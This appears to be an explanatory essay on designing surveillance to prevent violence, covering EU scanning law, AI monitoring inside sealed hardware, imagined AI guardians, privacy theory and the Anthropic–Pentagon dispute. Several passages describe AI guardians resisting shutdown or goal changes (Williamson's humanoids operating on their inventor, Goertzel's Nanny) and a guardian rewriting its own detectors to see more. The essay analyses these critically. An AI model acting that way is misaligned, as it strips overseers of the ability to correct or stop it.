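In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order companies to detect abuse material, including on encrypted services. Critics called it "Chat Control". The European Parliament's position, adopted in 2023, kept detection orders but would limit them to people with a suspected link to abuse and exempt end-to-end encryption. Entuc (2026) reports that in November 2025, after sustained protest, the member states' governments replaced compulsory detection in their version with voluntary detection and duties to reduce risk.

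Negotiations between the governments and Parliament began on 9 December 2025. A temporary law that let companies scan voluntarily was about to expire. According to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, the Commission asked for an extension to April 2028, but Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March 2026 by 311 votes to 228. The temporary law therefore lapsed after 3 April.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records a fourth round of negotiations on 11 May 2026. The negotiators endorsed a provisional agreement on companies' duty to report abuse material and discussed rules for removing and blocking it, but had not agreed on a final text. If the governments' version prevails, the law won't require client-side scanning, though companies could still choose to do it.

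### What a fixed search can do and an open question can't

Each of these searches starts from something specific, such as three places and times, a known member of a group, or a list of images. This can limit how much is monitored as well as how much is revealed. The FBI needed records from a few towers at particular times, not everybody's movements every day. SecureDNA checks only orders for DNA.

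Investigators have no list they can compare a message with to tell whether someone is about to hurt another person, and the evidence could appear in any conversation or purchase. A program that looks for this evidence has to process every conversation and purchase, along with enough context to interpret them. Cryptography can stop people from seeing this data, but the program still has to process it.

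The Commission's 2022 proposal included both kinds of search. It covered known images, which software can compare with a list, as well as new images and attempts by adults to groom children. To detect grooming, software would have to analyze private conversations and infer what the adult intended.

| Design | Question it answers | Coverage | Retention | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
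| Intersection warrant | Which phones were at all of these places? | Phones near those places at those times | Encrypted records, in a repository | The matching numbers |
| Private network search | Who else belongs to this group? | Everyone's contacts | The whole network, with the searcher | The members found, and a little about others |
| Apple's photo scanner | Does this account hold many known images? | Every photo on its way to iCloud | Photos the user was storing anyway | Matching photos, above the threshold |
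| AI that looks for planned violence | Is this person about to hurt someone? | Everything the person says or does that might matter | Depends on the design | Every alert, including the false ones |

Open questions also produce more false alarms, and hiding the data does not reduce them. Apple assumed that one harmless photo in a million would match its list. Nelson and colleagues' crisis filter wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of simulated harmless messages, a rate 8,000 times as high. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users sent one harmless message a week, a filter with that error rate would pass 9.6 million of them to reviewers.

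### Running the watcher inside sealed hardware

A program that answers an open question has to take in everything, but a designer can still control what leaves it. Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency", sketches such a system in *Security without Dystopia*. AI models would examine detailed data inside a secure boundary and follow any clue, but they could report only specific identifiers of a threat. Human investigators could make a limited number of queries about particular cases. Strong evidence would unlock more information, much as a subpoena does, and sensitive steps could require keys from several parties.

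Drexler's limit on queries is useful because it restricts abuse without relying on good intentions. Suppose the AI can send one signal per person per day, either "alert" or "no alert". In a year it can send at most 365 bits about anyone, about as much information as 46 typed characters. An official who tampered with the AI could make it signal that someone was a dissident, but couldn't use that channel to copy the person's diary. The protection weakens if an alert unlocks the underlying data, so the rules for unlocking it matter as much as the limit.

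Cryptography alone is still an impractical way to hide what a large model reads. In 2023 a system called PUMA ran a modest-sized language model under secure multiparty computation and took about five minutes to produce each token, which is roughly a word. Sealed hardware, called a trusted execution environment, is much faster. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory, so the machine's operator can't read it in the ordinary way. It also produces a signed statement of which software is running, and a user's device can refuse to send data unless that software matches a published version. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that sealing Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent.

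Companies have begun to offer AI services this way. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, and publishes its server software so that researchers can inspect it. In 2025 WhatsApp announced Private Processing, which can summarise messages without WhatsApp or its owner, Meta, reading them, and Google announced Private AI Compute. These services protect users' requests from the companies that process them, and show that a capable model can work on private data at scale. But the companies built them to help the user, and none of them tests whether a sealed model could find violent plots accurately.

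In 2025, Ilia Shumailov, Daniel Ramage and colleagues proposed a broader use, in which people who don't trust one another give their private information to a capable model in a constrained environment that keeps no memory and releases only the agreed answer. The model would act as a trusted intermediary in cases too complicated for cryptography. Bluemke and colleagues had earlier suggested something similar for AI therapy apps, whose makers could check that the model followed its guidelines without learning anything about a particular patient. A protector could use the same arrangement to check whether a conversation contained a credible threat, though the participants would have to trust the model's judgement as well as the hardware.

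The hardware isn't fully trustworthy either. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from sealed Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access, and the manufacturers don't claim that their chips resist such attacks. That may be acceptable if the threat is a remote hacker, but it is a serious weakness in a surveillance system because the state that runs the machines is one of the parties the seal is supposed to keep out. Putting the machines under the joint control of several institutions, as in an intersection warrant, would make tampering harder.

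Sealing can also make a false accusation harder to answer. If a system deletes everything it reads, a wrongly flagged person has no record to show that an alarming message came from a story or a joke. The designers could have the hardware keep an encrypted copy of each flagged conversation for a few months and require a court's key to open it. Suspects could then ask the court to see the whole exchange, but some innocent people's conversations would be stored for longer.

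## How much an AI guardian would have to see

In most of the systems described so far, a person takes the last step. A reviewer reads the flagged conversation, a court unlocks the record, or a police officer decides whether to knock on the door. A guardian AI could take that step itself. Novelists and researchers have imagined such guardians since at least the 1940s, and they disagree about how much one would have to observe and when it should act.

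### Guardians that writers have imagined

An especially watchful AI guardian appears in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947). Robots called humanoids open an office in a small town and promise to serve people and guard them from harm. One brain on a distant planet controls them all, and a humanoid explains that the brain "knows all that happens on many worlds". The humanoids send a robot to every home on a free trial. They know the name of Underhill, who sells a rival make of robot, because one of them has read the business cards inside his case. When he drives through a red light, a humanoid catches up and asks him to drive safely, but it has no interest in punishing him. It tells him that humanoids will soon drive every car, and that once they supervise everyone completely there will be no need for police.

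The humanoids protect people from accidents and from themselves, as well as from one another. They therefore take over driving, cooking and sport, and near the end they operate on the brain of their inventor, who has tried to shut them down. A guardian responsible only for harm between people could let Underhill cook, but it would still have a reason to stop him from driving, because he could injure someone else.

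In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a guardian called the "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. He calls it a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself. On a shared computer, the operating system checks permissions to stop one user's program from overwriting another user's files, whatever the reason for the change. If the Sysop worked the same way, it would need to detect whether a knife was about to enter someone who hadn't agreed to it, but not whether the person holding the knife was planning a murder. It would still have to monitor every object and every person.

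In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky pictured a beneficial superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes once nobody needs it. He didn't think its builders should program that picture into it directly. Such a guardian would be less noticeable than a humanoid in the hall, but until it vanished it could know just as much about people.

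Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to powerful surveillance systems worldwide and in control of robots, cars and buildings. Its main task would be to hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create a much more powerful AI safely, and it would have to give up control within 200 years. Goertzel says he hates anything that restricts his freedom, but compares the Nanny to government, which he finds both offensive and necessary. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that holds back superintelligence forever.

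Two of the goals Goertzel gives his AI Nanny affect ordinary violence. It should help to abolish involuntary death, which read literally includes murder, so an AI built to stop bioweapons might end up monitoring unhappy marriages to prevent killings. It should also avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This rule would let the Nanny do something that half the population opposed. Bostrom's limit is much stricter and would allow suppression only of what over 99 per cent of people reject.

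Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, thinks Goertzel's guardian would be too hard to control and suggests a simpler AI police force instead. He still calls the result a global surveillance state. A less intelligent guardian may be safer, but it doesn't need to observe any less. It may need to observe more, since a simple program can't make up for missing data by reasoning.

Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve scenarios for the future of AI, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises. In one, a benevolent AI dictator enforces strict rules and most people approve. In the book, its subjects wear bracelets that monitor them in real time and can sedate or kill them. In another, a "protector god" knows practically everything but hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Tegmark points out that it has to allow some preventable suffering, because stopping all of it would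 reveal the AI. The protector god therefore observes at least as much as the dictator but interferes much less. A "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, and does not intervene in ordinary conflicts between people.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a wealthy interstellar society run by AIs called Minds. According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, a Mind monitors everybody on its ship or artificial world, although people can tell it to stop and it apparently does, at least for a time. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the main character explains that a murderer gets a small robot, called a slap-drone, that "follows you around and makes sure you never do it again". The drone also ruins the murderer's social life, since few hosts want either of them at a party. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in Sci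 Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), asks why a society would need criminal justice once drones could supervise individuals at all times.

An AI guardian that acted only after a murder would still need to find out who committed it. In Banks's novel that is easy because everyone carries a communication device called a terminal, which makes it hard to get away with anything. The drone assigned to a murderer watches one person, but the system that assigns it has already gathered information about everyone. The Culture, the society in the novel, also has few murders, since its citizens can have almost anything they want. One of Banks's artificial worlds holds 30 billion people. At the real world's homicide rate, it would have about 1.5 million killings a year, and assigning drones afterwards would look like a poor way to protect people.

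| Guardian | What it observes | When it acts | Killings it lets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williamson's humanoids | Everyone, with a robot in every home | Before anyone can get hurt | Almost none |
| Yudkowsky's Sysop | Every physical action | When an action would harm someone who hasn't agreed to it | Almost none |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | People worldwide, online and offline | Mainly before a dangerous technology exists | Depends on how it interprets "involuntary death" |
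| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | Everyone, through a bracelet | When someone breaks a rule | Few |
| Tegmark's protector god | Nearly everything | When nobody will notice | Any whose prevention would reveal it |
| Tegmark's gatekeeper | Whatever could lead to a rival AI | Before the rival exists | Ordinary ones |
| The Culture's Minds | Everyone who hasn't asked them to stop | After a first killing | The first by each killer |

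### Three designs for a guardian

An AI guardian that protects people from one another could take one of three forms. An interceptor tries to stop every harm before it happens, a responder waits for someone to call for help, and a follower watches only people who have already hurt someone.

#### The interceptor

An interceptor has to watch everyone all the time and be close enough to reach them before the harm is done. Suppose its drones fly at 20 metres a second. If a punch takes half a second to land, a drone can stop it only from within 10 metres, even ignoring doors and the time it takes to accelerate. Stopping sudden attacks would therefore require something like the humanoid that Jack Williamson's fiction puts in every home. If an argument builds for two minutes before someone picks up a knife, the drone can start 2.4 kilometres away, but only if the interceptor recognises at the start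 where the argument is heading.

The interceptor would still miss some harms. Until the patient dies, a nurse who deliberately gives a fatal dose looks much like one who gives the correct dose. The interceptor could check the prescription, but then it would be monitoring medical care as well as violence. It would also have to decide within half a second whether two brothers were fighting or playing, and if it was quick to act, it would often separate brothers who were only playing.

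#### The responder

A responder needs to know almost nothing until somebody presses a button or says an agreed word. It then needs the caller's location and perhaps sound or video from the room. As with an emergency number, the person in danger decides when to start sharing information. An AI could improve on the emergency number by answering at once and sending a drone that arrives in a minute instead of a patrol car that arrives in ten.

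A guardian that acts only when called can't help a victim whom the attacker takes by surprise, or one whose attacker controls the phone. Infants can't call it, and adults may be too frightened to. It also wouldn't stop a pathogen, since the victims wouldn't know anyone had attacked them until they fell ill.

#### The follower

A guardian that follows people only after they offend does not prevent first offences. How serious this is depends on which offences lead it to follow someone. If it follows only killers, as in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, it prevents very few deaths, because few killers kill again. If it follows everyone with a record of serious violence, it can prevent more, but most of the people it follows would never have killed anybody.

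A drone assigned to an offender also sees his partner, children and visitors. If a court assigned drones to 2,000 people who each lived with two others, another 4,000 people who had done nothing would have a camera at home. The partner of a violent man might welcome this, but it would be a considerable shock to a new partner who knew nothing of his past.

| Design | People it watches | What it has to know | Main harms it lets through |
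| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interceptor | Everyone, always | What each person is doing and is about to do | Harms that look innocent until it is too late |
| Responder | Callers, during a call | Where the caller is and what is happening there | Surprise attacks, and attacks on people who can't or won't call |
| Follower | Known offenders and whoever is near them | Who has hurt someone before | Every first offence, and repeat offences by people whom nobody caught |

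### Whether a machine can invade privacy

An interceptor's designer could answer that no human would see what it saw. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, made a version of this argument in a 2005 *Washington Post* article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. Intelligence agencies collect far more messages than their officers can read, so computers first search the messages for names, telephone numbers and other clues. Posner argued that this search doesn't invade anyone's privacy, because a computer isn't a sentient being. He thought it even protected privacy, because it kept most messages from reaching an officer.

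Some philosophers think people lose privacy only when somebody learns something about them. Kevin Macnish (2018) imagines leaving a diary in a café and returning to find it, still closed, in front of a stranger. The owner has lost control of the diary and has good reason to worry, but Macnish thinks the owner's privacy is intact if the stranger hasn't opened it. The US Supreme Court took a related view in *United States v. Place* (1983), when it held that a dog sniffing luggage for drugs was not a search, partly because the sniff revealed only whether drugs were there.

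Posner was right about a lot, since gossip, blackmail and embarrassment all require a person who knows something. If software processes a recording of someone's evening with their family and then deletes it, their neighbours think no differently of them. But people behave differently when they think they are being recorded, and they may object to someone having power over them even if that person never uses it.

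#### Chilling effects

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months spanning June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks publicized the NSA's internet surveillance. The articles' combined views had risen from a low of about 2.2 million a month to about 3.0 million just before the leaks. Within two months they fell about 27 per cent, back to 2.2 million. They later dipped below 2 million and were still below 2.5 million 14 months after the leaks. Views of a comparison group of articles about American security agencies fell much less.

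Reading an encyclopaedia is legal nearly everywhere, and hardly any of these readers can have been terrorists, so Penney's result suggests that surveillance discouraged a lot of innocent curiosity. But part of the fall may have another cause. The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the leaks, probably raised interest in terrorism, which would have faded anyway. Articles about security agencies would not necessarily have followed the same pattern.

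The study doesn't directly refute Posner either. Readers in 2013 had no way of knowing whether software or an analyst would notice what they read, and many may have feared the analyst. The effect might be smaller if a government could convince people that only software was watching and that it would report only planned murders. But people would have to believe the government, and in 2013 they had just learned that it had been hiding the surveillance programme.

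An interceptor would probably inhibit people more than a program that only searches for clues, because it would act on what it saw. For example, someone writing a violent novel might reasonably wonder whether a drone would come to stop them.

#### Living under a power that could interfere

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argued that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kindly master may never get an order he dislikes, but the master could give one, so the slave has to stay on his good side. Pettit calls this domination, which means living under a power that can interfere in one's choices at will. The historian Quentin Skinner applied the idea to surveillance in a 2013 interview, saying that people lose liberty when somebody has the power to read their email, whether or not anyone reads it.

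On this view, whether the reader is a person or a program matters less than who could use the program and for what. A sealed computer that nobody can redirect gives its owner little power over anyone. But if the owner can change what it looks for with an overnight update, everyone it watches depends on the owner's goodwill, even if it reports no one for years.

Pettit thinks a law that citizens can contest and change may restrict them without dominating them. A defender of the guardian could say the same about an AI with a published mandate, an appeal process and an off switch under public control. That is a good reply if those controls work, but a guardian that could prevent its own shutdown would fail this test. Goertzel's Nanny comes close to failing it because he wants it to resist changes to its goals, although he also wants it to listen when thoughtful people tell it that it has misunderstood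 them.

### When the machine itself interferes

Posner was defending computers that pass clues to officers, who then decide what to do. Information that never reaches the officers can't lead to an arrest. But a program that can lock a door, disable a car or restrain someone can seriously affect a person using information that no human ever learns.

Suppose a man writes in his private diary that he would like to drive to his former wife's house and make her listen, and a program reads it. If the program can only alert an officer and doesn't, nothing happens to him. But if it controls his car and stops him from driving that night, he loses his evening and some of his freedom, even though no person has seen the diary. The program may have been right, but if it was wrong, no officer knows why it acted and he has no officer to persuade.

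The humanoids end Underhill's business, take over his home and supervise his family, even though nobody in his town spies on him, no official reads his file, and the humanoids don't gossip. A rule that no human may see their records would not have helped him.

Keeping people out of the review can also make errors harder to find. Suppose a guardian wrongly flags 1,000 innocent people in a city. A human reviewer might notice that half of them are butchers. If the guardian disables their cars without any review, each owner knows only about his own. So an AI that interferes needs more human inspection of its decisions than one that only sorts data, and the inspectors have to see some of the data behind those decisions.

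Posner said that a computer can't invade privacy because it isn't sentient. But nobody knows whether a guardian intelligent enough to understand a marriage would have experiences of its own. If it did, Posner's argument wouldn't apply to it, and the people it watched would have a sentient stranger in their house.

### Separating the detectors from the guardian

One way to limit what the guardian sees is to give it no direct access to the sensors. Small programs in each building would listen for violence, process the sound there and send the guardian only an alarm and an address. Ordinary products already do something like this. Amazon has sold speakers that listen for breaking glass, and recent iPhones call for help when their sensors detect a car crash.

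Suppose the city has 400,000 homes, and that each detector raises a false alarm once every ten years. That would be much better than most people's smoke alarms, but it would still mean 40,000 false alarms a year, or about 110 a day. If 500 serious assaults a year take place in homes and the detectors catch 90 per cent of them, 450 alarms a year are real, or about 1 per cent of the total.

The guardian then has to decide how to respond to an alarm that is probably false. It could send a drone each time, ask through a loudspeaker whether everyone is all right (though an abuser could be the one who answers), or look at a recording. If each alarm unlocked ten minutes of recording, the guardian would see about 6,700 of the 3.5 billion hours of home life in the 400,000 homes each year, or about two hours in every million. It would learn very little compared with a guardian that received every feed,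 although the sensors would still be in every room.

A narrow detector is also easier to test than the guardian. By the rule of thumb for false positives, a detector that ran in 30 homes for a year without a false alarm would probably have a true rate of no more than one false alarm per home every ten years. The homes would have to include toddlers, teenagers who shout at video games, and people who watch war films with the volume up. Developers can easily miss cases like these. In the winter of 2022–23, emergency dispatchers near Colorado's ski resorts received many automatic calls from iPhones and Apple Watches that had mistaken skiing for car crashes.

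The separation limits what can be prevented, because the detectors recognise only violence that is already under way. They would detect the sound of a fight but miss someone quietly buying poison or planning an ambush. A detector for planning would have to interpret whole conversations, which would in effect make it another guardian.

The arrangement also fails if the guardian can rewrite the detectors. A guardian ordered to prevent all harm would have a good reason to rewrite them, since each killing they missed would be evidence that they were too narrow. Somebody else would therefore have to control the detectors' software, and the guardian would have to receive alarms through a channel with too little capacity to carry anything else. Even then, the guardian would learn something from the alarms over time. A home that sends six in a month is probably an unhappy one, even if the guardian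 never hears the arguments.

### Inferring danger from very little

A very intelligent guardian might not need sensors in every room if it could infer what happened there from other evidence. Goertzel, asked how the Nanny would recognise a dangerous invention, compared it to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. If a guardian could identify would-be killers from their purchases and public movements, it would not have to monitor homes.

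Existing systems can infer a lot about people from little data. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel (2013) used the Facebook "likes" of 58,000 volunteers to predict private traits. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model told them apart 88 per cent of the time, although fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay. Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to infer traits such as location, income and sex from real Reddit users' comments. Its first guess was correct up to 85 per cent of the time, and today's models are much more capable.

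These results weaken the privacy case for inference. The men who liked no gay pages had in effect chosen not to disclose that they were gay. Inference required less surveillance, since nobody had to follow them or read their messages, but whoever ran the model still learned the same fact. Inference is also harder to refuse than a camera, because people can't stop others who resemble them from supplying the training data, and most will never hear what was inferred about them.

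Information theorists have proved that processing data can't add information about what the data describes, so even a very intelligent guardian is limited by what it observes. If 51 people in a city of one million will kill someone this year, a guardian that wants an even chance of being right when it identifies a resident as a future killer needs evidence about 19,600 times as common among killers as among everyone else. Four or five independent clues would be enough if each were ten times as common among killers. For Bostrom's one person in a million, the guardian would need six such clues.

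A planned murder might leave clues in someone's purchases and travel. A killing that grows out of an argument leaves no such clues beforehand, because nobody intends it until the argument happens. The guardian could tell which men are quick to anger, but acting on that would mean treating temperament as evidence of a crime. However intelligent it was, it would miss these sudden killings unless it watched people in real time.

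Inference also makes limits on data collection less useful as a safeguard. If a capable guardian can work out what happens in a house from its electricity use and shopping, a law against cameras in the house doesn't keep the guardian from knowing. The law would have to restrict what the guardian may ask, what it may remember and what it may do with the answer, as structured transparency tries to do. Banks's Minds rely on custom instead. They could read people's thoughts but regard doing so as shameful, and in *Excession* (1996) the other ships shun one that does it, even though it uses the ability to find people guilty of atrocities. Custom works in the novel because the other Minds are powerful enough for their disapproval to matter, but a single guardian would have no equals to disapprove of it.

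### One city, protected in layers

A city can combine several designs and use the more intrusive ones on fewer people. The figures below illustrate roughly what such a mixture could achieve in the city of one million with 51 killings a year, but no city has run this system.

Suppose the 51 killings divide like this. Twenty grow out of sudden quarrels, 14 involve gangs or other criminal groups, 12 victims die at the hands of a partner or relative, and lone people with no record plan the other five. The guardian works in four layers:

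1. It answers calls for help, and a drone reaches most callers within a minute.
2. It sorts the threats that residents report and passes the serious ones to a human team.
3. It follows 2,000 people with a record of serious violence, on a court order that expires unless the court renews it. Those in gangs also get the warnings and offers of help that focused deterrence uses.
4. Detectors in the 5 per cent of public places with the most violence send an alarm when a fight begins.

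Suppose that following offenders prevents half of the group killings and half of the killings at home, where earlier reports have often identified the abuser. Suppose also that calls for help save two more people at home and five in quarrels, the street detectors stop three quarrels from becoming fatal, and a friend's report stops one planned attack.

| Layer | What it senses | What it reveals to the guardian | Killings prevented |
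| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls for help | Nothing until someone calls | The caller's location and surroundings | 7 |
| Reported threats | Nothing beyond the reports | What the reporter chose to say | 1 |
| Known offenders | 2,000 people and those around them | What those people do | 13 |
| Street detectors | Sound and movement in the most violent places | An alarm and a location | 3 |
| Total | | | 24 |

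Twenty-seven people still die, twelve in sudden quarrels, seven in gang violence, four at home and four in attacks that someone planned alone. If the layers worked half as well, about 39 people would die. The layer that follows convicted offenders follows about 150 of them for a year for each life it saves, and almost none of them would have killed anyone that year. The system is still far more selective than one that watches everyone.

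The city could go further and put a sealed violence detector in every home. If that prevented five of the remaining 27 deaths, the 40,000 false alarms a year would come to 8,000 for each life saved. Some people would think this worthwhile if each alarm led only to a voice asking whether the residents were all right. Others would accept a detector only in the homes of people who ask for one, and in those where a court has found that an infant or a disabled adult is in danger.

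A perfect interceptor would save all 27 lives but would have to watch a million people to do it, or about 37,000 people for a year for each additional life saved. Whether that is too much surveillance depends on how much people mind being watched. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over $13 million, which makes 27 lives worth about $350 a year to each resident. Anyone who would pay more than that to keep a robot out of their bedroom values their privacy more than the extra protection from homicide. Preventing assaults as well would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot. The calculation leaves out domination, because nobody can put a dollar value on the chance that the interceptor, or whoever controls it, turns against the people it protects.

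All of these systems look less impressive beside an ordinary peaceful city. Japan's homicide rate is about 0.2 per 100,000, so a Japanese city of a million people has about two killings a year without a guardian or sensors in people's homes. Strict gun laws, an older population and low poverty probably explain some of the difference, and other cities can't simply copy them. But a city with 51 killings a year can try many other measures before it needs to know what everyone is doing.

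## Keeping a monitoring system from being turned to other uses

The limits on that city's guardian would last only as long as people kept to them. A software update could let the detectors that listen for fights recognise protest chants. The court that lets drones follow 2,000 violent offenders could later let them follow burglars, and then people who organise strikes. A monitoring system can stay in use after the government that approved it has gone, so anyone deciding whether to build one has to consider what later governments might do with it.

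### Building early and keeping the system on standby

One way to avoid this danger is to build no monitoring system until a threat requires one. Bostrom thinks waiting could be fatal, because the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. A system like his High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build, and winning political support would take even longer. He imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a paper and, a week later, a blogger who wants more readers explaining how anybody could use the result for mass destruction.

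He also doubts that an emergency would lead states to agree quickly. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that a nuclear war could start by accident. Eliminating most of the weapons would have reduced that risk and saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. With a new technology, governments might not even be able to explain the danger without spreading the knowledge that causes it.

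Bostrom therefore suggests that states could develop the capacity for surveillance and interception in advance, but use only a little of it at first. He admits that a system on standby would still cause some of the harms of one in full use.

Keeping the system on standby also has a practical difficulty. If a state waited to manufacture the wearable cameras, making one for everybody on Earth would take more than two years, even at ten million a day. If everyone already had a camera that was switched off, the state could start quickly, but nobody would know the system's error rates, because it would never have watched a whole population. Testing it properly would mean switching it on for a great many people, so the better prepared the system was, the closer it would come to what its opponents fear. A spare vaccine factory doesn't have this problem, since it is no use to a tyrant, but it helps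 only against disease.

Bostrom quotes an objection from Julian Sanchez, an American writer on privacy. Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities could switch on only with a warrant, and supposed that the authorities obeyed the law scrupulously for many years. Such a system would still be "difficult to dismantle", he wrote, and too powerful if it were controlled by people who would use it out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. One bad government would be enough to misuse the system, and the longer the system lasts, the more likely it is that such a government will take power. If the chance of that were 1 per cent a year, it would be about 39 per cent over 50 years.

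Bostrom accepts that such a monitoring system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that building it is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. He replies that the system could be designed to require the consent of several independent bodies before it operates. He also argues that building it carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, by pre-empting a worse system that a frightened government would build in a crisis. Even if the risk rose, he thinks it might be worth accepting.

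To put the argument about pre-emption in numbers, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a crisis leads to a rushed system, and that one rushed system in five becomes a tyranny. The risk of tyranny is then 2 per cent. If an early, careful project cuts the chance of a rushed system to 2 per cent, the risk from rushed systems falls to 0.4 per cent. The project lowers the total risk only if its own chance of becoming a tyranny is below 1.6 per cent.

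History partly supports Bostrom here. Within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, the US government began secretly collecting Americans' telephone records without a court's approval. But in doing so it bypassed a careful system that Congress had already created in calmer times. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, passed after an inquiry into earlier abuses, required the approval of a special court.

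### Systems that changed purpose

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth signals to record which phones had been near one another, so that health officials could trace people exposed to Covid-19. In June the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could demand it for criminal investigations. Nearly 80 per cent of residents had joined the programme by then. The police had tried to use the data once, in a murder case, but had found nothing useful.

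Balakrishnan said that he hadn't thought of the criminal procedure code when he made his promise. The code already let the police demand almost any data, so the app's purpose changed without anybody planning it. In February 2021 parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. This restrained the police, but it also wrote into law a use of the data that broke the promise. The government wound the programme down two years later.

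In September 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general told the US Senate that he knew of 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse by individual employees since 2003. Most involved partners, former partners or other love interests. On his first day with access to the system, one man looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. A routine review found the searches four days later, and he lost rank and pay. Several other cases came to light only because the employees confessed, so there were probably more than 12.

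US licence-plate readers provide more recent examples. These roadside cameras record every passing car, and the largest supplier, Flock Safety, lets police forces search one another's cameras. Cities generally bought them to find stolen cars, wanted suspects and missing people. Police have also used them in other ways:

- A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, searched for his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new partner's 64 times. He resigned in 2023 and later lost his police licence.
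- In May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records released later showed that his office had opened a "death investigation" and asked prosecutors about charging her.
- Local police ran searches for federal immigration officers. In August 2025 Illinois found that Flock had given the US border agency access to cameras in the state, in breach of a state law. Flock paused its trials with federal agencies.
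- In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

The Kansas chief broke the rules, and an audit could have caught him. The Texas officer apparently broke none, because the network allowed searches for almost any police purpose. Auditors who only check whether officers follow the rules can't prevent a system from being put to new uses that the rules allow.

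None of these systems produced a tyranny, and police ran a vast number of ordinary searches over the same period. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how likely a monitoring system is to end in lasting oppression, but much better evidence that an official's statement of purpose won't by itself keep a system to that purpose.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit by contract what the US government could do with its AI model, Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous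 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Anthropic's chief executive supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but argued that the law on domestic surveillance had fallen behind AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine records that may be harmless individually into a picture of anybody's life, and can do this for a whole population.

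Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The Pentagon and Anthropic therefore seemed to agree in opposing mass surveillance, but they differed over who should decide what it included, since combining purchased records could be lawful and still be what Anthropic meant by the term. Combining records would also need no new cameras. If the records are already for sale and the model is already installed, part of a standby system exists even though nobody decided to build one.

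On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He formally did so in March under two laws, and the courts have since disagreed about them:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, finds that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She strikes down one designation and blocks the government-wide ban. |
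| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |
| 18 November | The government urges the court to refuse. |

The appeals court majority that upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic thought it reasonable to worry that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). They read the statute as covering such a risk even if the supplier meant no harm, but the dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Morse predicted on 20 November, while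 the request for a rehearing was still pending, that the full court would grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

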